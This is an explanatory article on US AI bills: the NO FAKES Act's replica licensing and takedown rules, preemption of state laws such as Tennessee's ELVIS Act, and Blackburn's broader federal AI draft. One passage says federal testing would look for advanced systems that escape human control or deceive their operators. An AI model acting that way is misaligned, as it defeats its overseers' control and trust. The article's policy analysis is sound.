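The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) would give every individual, famous or not, a federal property right to authorise digital replicas of their voice or visual likeness. A digital replica must be computer-generated, highly realistic and readily identifiable as that person. The bill therefore doesn't apply to human impressionists, but the ELVIS Act can.

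People could license this right but could not sell it outright while alive, and creditors could not take it in a bankruptcy. A licence could last at most ten years and would have to be in writing, with a reasonably specific description of the intended uses. A licence for someone under 18 could last at most five years, would need a court's approval, and would end when the person turned 18. These limits would make it harder for a company to get permanent control of a young performer's voice in a first contract. Union agreements that deal with digital replicas would be exempt from these limits.

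After a person's death, the right would pass to the heirs for ten years. They could renew it for five years at a time if they registered with the Copyright Office and had made authorised public use of the voice or likeness in the previous two years. Keeping a recording on sale would count as use. The right would end no later than 70 years after the death. Elvis Presley died in 1977, so his heirs could probably register and renew the right until 2047.

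The bill would make people liable for making an unauthorised replica available to the public. It would also make them liable for supplying a tool designed mainly to imitate specific people without permission, or for marketing a tool for that purpose. A general voice generator would not normally qualify. People would be liable only if they knew the replica or tool was unauthorised, or deliberately avoided finding out. A platform that hosts other people's uploads would normally be liable only after receiving a notice.

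Suppose a fan uploads a song in a computer-generated imitation of a singer's voice. The singer, or a record label with an exclusive contract, sends the platform an electronically signed notice. To protect itself from liability, the platform must remove the song as soon as feasible and tell the fan. A site mainly for users' uploads must also block later copies that match the song's digital fingerprint, a code that identifies the file.

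The fan might reply that the song is a parody. The bill exempts parody, satire, commentary, criticism and scholarship, as well as news and sports coverage, fleeting uses, and documentaries or biographical works that do not pass for authentic recordings. None of these exemptions applies to sexually explicit replicas. To claim an exemption, the fan must send a counter-notice signed in front of a notary, explain under penalty of perjury why the song is lawful, and agree to be sued in federal court. The platform may restore the song after 14 days unless the singer sues, but it does not have to.

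If the singer sues and wins, the fan owes either $5,000 for the song or the singer's actual losses plus the fan's profits, whichever is more. A platform could owe $25,000 for each work if it made a good-faith effort to follow the rules, and up to $750,000 if it did not. Labelling the song as AI-generated is not a defence. Anyone who knowingly misrepresents the facts in a notice or counter-notice owes at least $25,000, and failing to consider the exemptions in good faith counts as a knowing misrepresentation.

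### Free speech and the committee vote

The Judiciary Committee approved the bill by voice vote on 18 June. Three Republicans, Mike Lee of Utah, Eric Schmitt of Missouri and Cruz, expressed reservations, mostly about free speech, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee*. Lee warned that the bill might "inadvertently chill free speech", though he hoped to work with its supporters on a solution. The California Democrat Alex Padilla also had reservations. He thought the new version was much better but wanted more work on its requirements for music streaming services, video game developers and platforms of all sizes that host user content.

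Opponents outside Congress were blunter. NetChoice, an industry group, told Roll Call that the penalties gave platforms a "dangerous financial incentive" to remove lawful material and that the counter-notice system was unworkable. In *Tell Congress* (Trendacosta, 2026), the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called the bill another layer of internet censorship.

Coons described the bill as a "real compromise". The office of Representative Salazar, one of its House sponsors, pointed to the counter-notice process and to new exemptions for libraries, archives and research institutions. Some of the companies the bill would regulate, including YouTube and TikTok, also support it. SAG-AFTRA, the actors' and broadcasters' union, collected more than 16,000 signatures in support of it.

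The critics have the stronger argument about counter-notices. A singer can start a removal with an electronic signature, but a fan who contests it has to find a notary and risk a federal lawsuit over a song that may earn nothing. The platform has little reason to help the fan, because it risks damages if it leaves up an unlawful replica and faces no penalty under the bill for taking down a lawful parody. The fine for false notices should deter some abuse, but only if the fan is willing to go to court. Letting the fan sign electronically too would reduce this imbalance without weakening the singer's right.

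The committee sent the bill to the full Senate on 24 June. As with KOSA, no floor vote had been reported by early December.

### The state laws that would survive

At the committee vote, Blackburn said that America needed "one set of rules for AI" and that the NO FAKES Act was a critical part of it. The bill's preemption clause, however, would still let state laws differ. It overrides state-law claims about digital replicas in "an expressive work", which the bill does not define but which presumably includes songs and films. It exempts claims about digital replicas that state law already allowed on 2 January 2025, and a matching exemption covers claims against suppliers of tools for making replicas. States could also keep or pass laws on sexually explicit replicas and on replicas related to elections.

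The ELVIS Act took effect in July 2024, six months before the cut-off date, so it would almost certainly survive, including its rule on tools. A lawsuit over a computer-generated song plainly concerns digital replicas, though a company might argue that the act itself does not because it never mentions AI. A singer in Nashville could therefore sue under the federal law, the Tennessee law or both. The federal law would not affect claims against human impressionists, since those involve no digital replica.

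States that had not acted by the cut-off date would lose more. If one of them copied the ELVIS Act in 2027, the federal law would block the new state law's use against computer-generated songs. Tennessee could not add a new claim of that kind either. NetChoice complained that the bill "fails to deliver the uniform national standard its sponsors promised". Judging by the text, it is right, because the older state laws would still differ from one another.

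KOSA appears to leave states even more freedom. The House version overrides state laws only where they conflict with it, and expressly allows states to give minors greater protection. It also preserves state law on contracts, injuries and defective products. Josh Golin, whose organisation Fairplay campaigns for the Senate version, told CT Mirror that both chambers agreed states should be able to "continue to pass and enforce their own laws". If he is right about the Senate text, states could go further than KOSA on children's safety, and Minnesota could still restrict companion chatbots. KOSA would not override the ELVIS Act in any case, because a law about control of one's voice does not conflict with rules on how platforms treat children.

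Blackburn had named KOSA as an example of a preemptive federal law. But according to Golin, it would set a national minimum that any state could exceed, so a company that wanted one set of children's safety rules would still have to follow any stricter state laws.

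## Her own plan to override state AI laws

After the Senate removed the moratorium in July 2025, supporters of preemption tried to include it in the annual defence bill. Congress left it out, rejecting the idea for the second time, as the National Law Review noted. President Trump then signed an executive order against state AI laws on 11 December 2025. Eight days later Blackburn published the outline of a federal AI law, and on 18 March 2026 she released a full discussion draft, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. She promised "one federal rulebook", but the draft would override very few state laws.

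### The executive order and "AI amnesty"

While the order was still a proposal, Blackburn's spokesperson said the senator also wanted a federal framework, but one designed to "protect children, consumers, creators, and conservatives", according to Fox News' *Artificial intelligence will be a 'fundamental infrastructure' for every company*.

The order told federal agencies to identify state AI laws that "warrant change", created a task force to challenge such laws in court, and restricted broadband grants for states with laws the administration opposed. It also began work on a national framework, according to Route Fifty's *Trump signs order targeting 'cumbersome' state AI regulation* (2025). A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, so the administration needed lawsuits, funding restrictions or an act of Congress to block or change these laws.

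Blackburn welcomed the order. In her office's *Blackburn Unveils National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), she said that Trump had "rightfully called on Congress to pass federal standards" instead of "pushing AI amnesty". She did not define "AI amnesty", but it fits the moratorium, which included no federal rules to replace state laws.

Her praise fits only part of the order. Trump did ask for legislation, but the lawsuits and the broadband condition could weaken state laws before Congress passed a federal one. Cruz had used broadband money for the same purpose. Blackburn repeated her sentence about amnesty in March without mentioning the lawsuits or the grants (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

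### What the draft would require of AI companies

Blackburn worked on the draft with the White House and expected negotiations to continue, according to Axios' *Blackburn rolls out updated AI plan in bid to lead Trump's agenda* (2026). The draft's full name includes the words "Eliminating Regulatory Interstate Chaos". The *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act* (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn) contains versions of KOSA and the NO FAKES Act, and much of the rest would make it easier to sue technology companies.

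It begins with a duty of care. The text applies this duty only to developers of chatbots that can talk about a wide range of subjects, although her summary describes it as a duty on AI developers. They would have to take reasonable care to prevent foreseeable harm to users that the chatbot's design, development and operation contributed to. The duty protects users of any age and does not list particular harms, unlike KOSA, which lists particular harms to minors. The FTC would set minimum safeguards, which it and state attorneys general could enforce.

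Another part of the draft would ban minors from using AI companions. Companies would have to freeze every existing chatbot account until they had verified the user's age, and typing in a date of birth would not be enough. This part of the draft would therefore require age checks for adults as well as children, whereas KOSA's sponsors can say that their bill does not require them.

The girl's family could also sue in federal court, under a part of the draft that treats AI systems like other products. They could argue that the developer designed the chatbot carelessly or failed to warn of its dangers. They could also argue that the chatbot was defective and unreasonably dangerous, which would make the developer liable even if it had taken all possible care. The family could claim for psychological as well as physical harm, and the developer could not avoid liability by putting a waiver in its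 terms of service.

Two further changes would affect much of the internet and the AI industry:

- Section 230, the 1996 law that protects platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post, would end two years after the draft became law.
- Copying or processing copyrighted works to train AI without permission would no longer count as fair use, the rule that allows some copying without the owner's consent.

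Blackburn's position on Section 230 hardened between December and March. Her office's December outline, *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*, would have kept the law and removed protection only from platforms that purposefully facilitated or solicited criminal material. Under the March draft, a small forum with no AI on it could be sued for defamation over a user's post.

The copyright change would settle in the owners' favour a question still before the courts. It would also require courts to presume that a model trained on another model's output contained the copyrighted material used to train the earlier model. The developer would have to rebut this with "clear and convincing evidence", a high standard in a civil case, which might be hard without knowing what the earlier model was trained on.

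### Political bias and advanced models

The draft would require independent annual audits of "high-risk" AI systems for discrimination by viewpoint or political affiliation. The FTC would decide which systems are high-risk based on their use in areas such as education, employment and law enforcement. A general chatbot might not qualify, even though Blackburn justified the audits by citing what she called a consistent pattern of bias against conservative figures. Companies would have to report the results to the FTC, but the draft does not expressly require them to correct any bias the auditors find.

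The draft would let federal agencies buy only language models developed to be truthful and politically neutral. To count as neutral, a model must not be manipulated in favour of "an ideological dogma, such as diversity, equity, and inclusion". The draft gives no example of a dogma that conservatives might favour, so an agency applying the rule could easily look harder for liberal bias than for conservative bias.

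The provisions on catastrophic risk are more demanding and cover systems trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers of these systems would have to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over their code, training data and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) if asked. Testers would look for signs that a system might escape human control, deceive its operators or help an adversary build weapons. Anyone who released such a system without complying would owe at least $1 million a day.

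But developers would not have to pass the tests. The ban on release applies only to those who don't take part or who withhold information, and the draft gives the department no express power to stop a cooperative developer from releasing a model that did badly. The department would report the risks and recommend permanent rules to Congress within 360 days. It would also have to prepare options, possibly including nationalisation, for dealing with superintelligence, which the draft defines roughly as AI that matches or exceeds people at most tasks and could modify itself beyond human control.

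### The state laws it would override

To address catastrophic risk, the December outline would have required the largest developers to write and follow safety protocols, publish reports on their models and report regularly to the Department of Homeland Security. In return, it would have overridden state laws on how those developers manage catastrophic risk. The March draft contains neither the requirements nor the override. A law such as Illinois' Senate Bill 315, which imposes transparency rules on the largest AI models, would have been at risk under the outline but would probably survive under the draft.

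The remaining clauses each apply to one part of the draft, except the last, which applies to all of it.

| Part of the draft | State laws overridden | State laws spared |
|---|---|---|
| KOSA | Laws that conflict with it | Laws that give minors greater protection |
| Age checks for chatbots and the ban on AI companions for minors | None named | Laws at least as protective of chatbot users |
| Liability for defective AI products | Laws that conflict with it | All others |
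| NO FAKES Act | New claims over digital replicas in expressive works | Claims that existed before the act; rules on sexually explicit and election-related replicas |
| The whole act | None | Any "generally applicable law" |

The provisions on a duty of care for chatbots, bias audits and the testing of advanced models have no preemption clause of their own. As with any federal statute, a court could still set aside a state law that made it impossible to obey the federal one, but a company can usually comply with two sets of safety rules by following the stricter one.

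Blackburn's draft, like the separate NO FAKES bill, would leave Tennessee's ELVIS Act in force. If another state copied that act later, its law might not work against computer-generated songs under either bill. The copy would have a better chance under the draft, because a law that never mentions AI might count as generally applicable. The draft would also preserve any claim that exists when it becomes law, whereas the NO FAKES bill's cut-off date has already passed.

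Minnesota's proposed limits on companion chatbots for minors would also be fairly safe from being overridden. The draft lets states match or exceed the federal ban, and it does not expressly override weaker laws. Its clause on generally applicable laws resembles the exemption in Blackburn's 2025 deal with Cruz but lacks the burden condition.

Repealing Section 230 would give states more power in one respect, by removing an existing form of preemption that blocks many lawsuits under state law.

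The draft would take little away from the states and add much federal liability, so by Blackburn's own standard it is not an amnesty. But because it would leave most state law in place, it would not create one rulebook. The family in the earlier example could sue under both the federal product rules and their state's negligence law, and the company would have to defend against both claims. *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, similarly noted that the clause on generally applicable laws might leave states substantial room.

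Some of her supporters described a broader bill than the one she had released. Mike Davis, the conservative lawyer who had attacked the deal with Cruz, said the bill carried out Trump's policy of ending the "50-state patchwork" and stopping state rules on algorithmic discrimination. No clause in the draft expressly overrides those rules.

### The gap between Blackburn and the White House

Two days after Blackburn released the draft, the administration published its own recommendations to Congress. It called for preempting state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" and for barring states from regulating AI development at all, on the ground that it is inherently interstate. States would keep their zoning powers, control over their own use of AI, and generally applicable laws, including those on fraud and child protection. In *Trump Administration Takes Major Steps Toward Comprehensive Federal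 AI Regulation* (2026), the law firm Latham & Watkins judged Blackburn's approach to preemption more limited.

They also disagreed about what companies should have to do in return. The administration believed training AI on copyrighted works was lawful and wanted Congress to leave the question to the courts. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned against "open-ended liability" in rules to protect children, and a technology company might see Blackburn's duty of care that way. The two sides were closer on digital replicas, age checks and electricity bills.

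Blackburn played down these differences. In April she said her draft would accomplish the framework's "six key objectives", from protecting children to training workers. Latham & Watkins counted seven parts in the framework, the seventh of which was preemption of state AI laws.

Blackburn (2026) made her public case in *America Needs One Rulebook for Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that technology companies should owe their customers a duty of care, as the makers of planes, coffee pots and medicines do. This is a good argument for federal safety rules, but it does not show why they should override state rules, since makers of coffee pots can also be sued under state law. She also wrote that the bill would let individuals sue companies that trained AI on their data without explicit consent. The December outline included that general right, but the March draft gives only narrower rights,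 such as a way for copyright owners to find out whether a company used their work.

*Blackburn Announces Growing Momentum for TRUMP AMERICA AI Act* (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2026) lists supporters including record companies, film studios, Nashville songwriters, bereaved parents and several groups concerned with AI safety, but no AI developers. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, called parts of the draft a "strong starting point" for negotiation. But to pass a bill, Blackburn would also need Republicans who wanted broader preemption and less liability.

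### The June talks

In June 2026 Blackburn led talks with the White House on a smaller package that would have paired preemption with KOSA, the NO FAKES Act and a requirement that app stores check users' ages.

Some accounts of the talks described a three-year block on state AI laws, and others described subject-matter preemption, which would override state laws only on the topics the federal law regulated. A general three-year block would suspend a law like the one in Illinois, but subject-matter preemption would not, because neither KOSA nor the NO FAKES Act deals with catastrophic risk. But Minnesota might do worse under subject-matter preemption if the package regulated children's use of chatbots, because the state could lose its power over that subject permanently instead of for three years.

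Blackburn's March draft deals with state laws topic by topic, which suggests subject-matter preemption. The three-year figure may have come from another bill. On 4 June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft that would preempt state laws on developing AI models for three years, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). But Blackburn might have accepted a time limit in June that she had left out in March, since she had agreed to a five-year pause a year earlier.

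Blackburn had spent years trying to pass her two bills, and the administration had failed to get preemption through Congress. A trade might win votes that neither could find alone. A combined bill would also meet the condition she had set when she withdrew from the deal with Cruz, because the federal protections would come at the same time as the limits on states.

Free-speech groups had little reason to accept her plan. They already objected to KOSA's duty of care and the NO FAKES Act's takedown system, and age checks in app stores could affect every adult who downloads an app. Combining these measures in one bill would also make it harder for senators to vote against any one of them.

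For child-safety advocates, the value of the trade depended on its wording. The version of KOSA they knew would let states pass stricter rules, but a broad block on state laws could prevent that. Advocates would gain a national minimum standard but might lose stronger state rules on chatbots, which KOSA mostly doesn't cover.

The mismatch was worse for people who wanted a separate law on advanced AI. Under a general block, states would give up their rules on the most powerful models in exchange for protections against social media and fake songs. Some of these people objected strongly even to the House draft, which did contain rules for large developers. Steinhauser, who had praised Blackburn's draft in April, said of the House bill that "the states should continue to lead on AI protections", according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Sacha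 Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, said the bill "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". Blackburn's March draft mostly avoids that objection, but a package with a three-year block would not have.

The talks did not produce a law. KOSA and the NO FAKES Act went through Senate committees as separate bills, and the wider draft remained a proposal. The law firm Alston & Bird had predicted in March that a draft so broad would need long negotiations and perhaps restructuring.

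By September, Cruz, Klobuchar and John Thune, the Republican leader, were holding their own negotiations, which gave preemption a route through the Senate that did not depend on Blackburn. In an interview on 17 September about calls for Congress to regulate AI, she said that Democrats did not want to give Republicans and Trump "a win" (Fox Business, *Democrats do not want to give GOP, Trump 'a win'*, 2026). That explains at most part of the delay, since Republicans also disagreed among themselves about liability, copyright and state powers. By early December, Congress had still not passed a general override of state AI laws.

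### Her election as governor

Blackburn was by then running for governor of Tennessee. She won on 3 November 2026 by 2.5 percentage points, the closest margin in 130 years, according to *Tennessee elects first female governor* (Davis, 2026). *Blackburn pivots to affordability after surviving blue wave as Tennessee governor-elect* (Bacallao, 2026) reports that she received 45.5 per cent of the vote. She will succeed Bill Lee, who signed the ELVIS Act. She must leave the Senate to take office, so another senator will have to take up her draft for it to go any further.

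The day after the election, she outlined plans that included the cost of living and roads. In her September interview, she had discussed the growth of data centres in Tennessee, which affects both household bills and the state's infrastructure, citing the strain on the electricity grid and legislation to protect ratepayers. Her federal draft would have the Energy Department seek agreements with data centre operators to protect consumers from higher bills, and operators that refused would lose some federal incentives. As governor she will not control those incentives, but even the White House's framework would let states keep their zoning power over where data centres are built.
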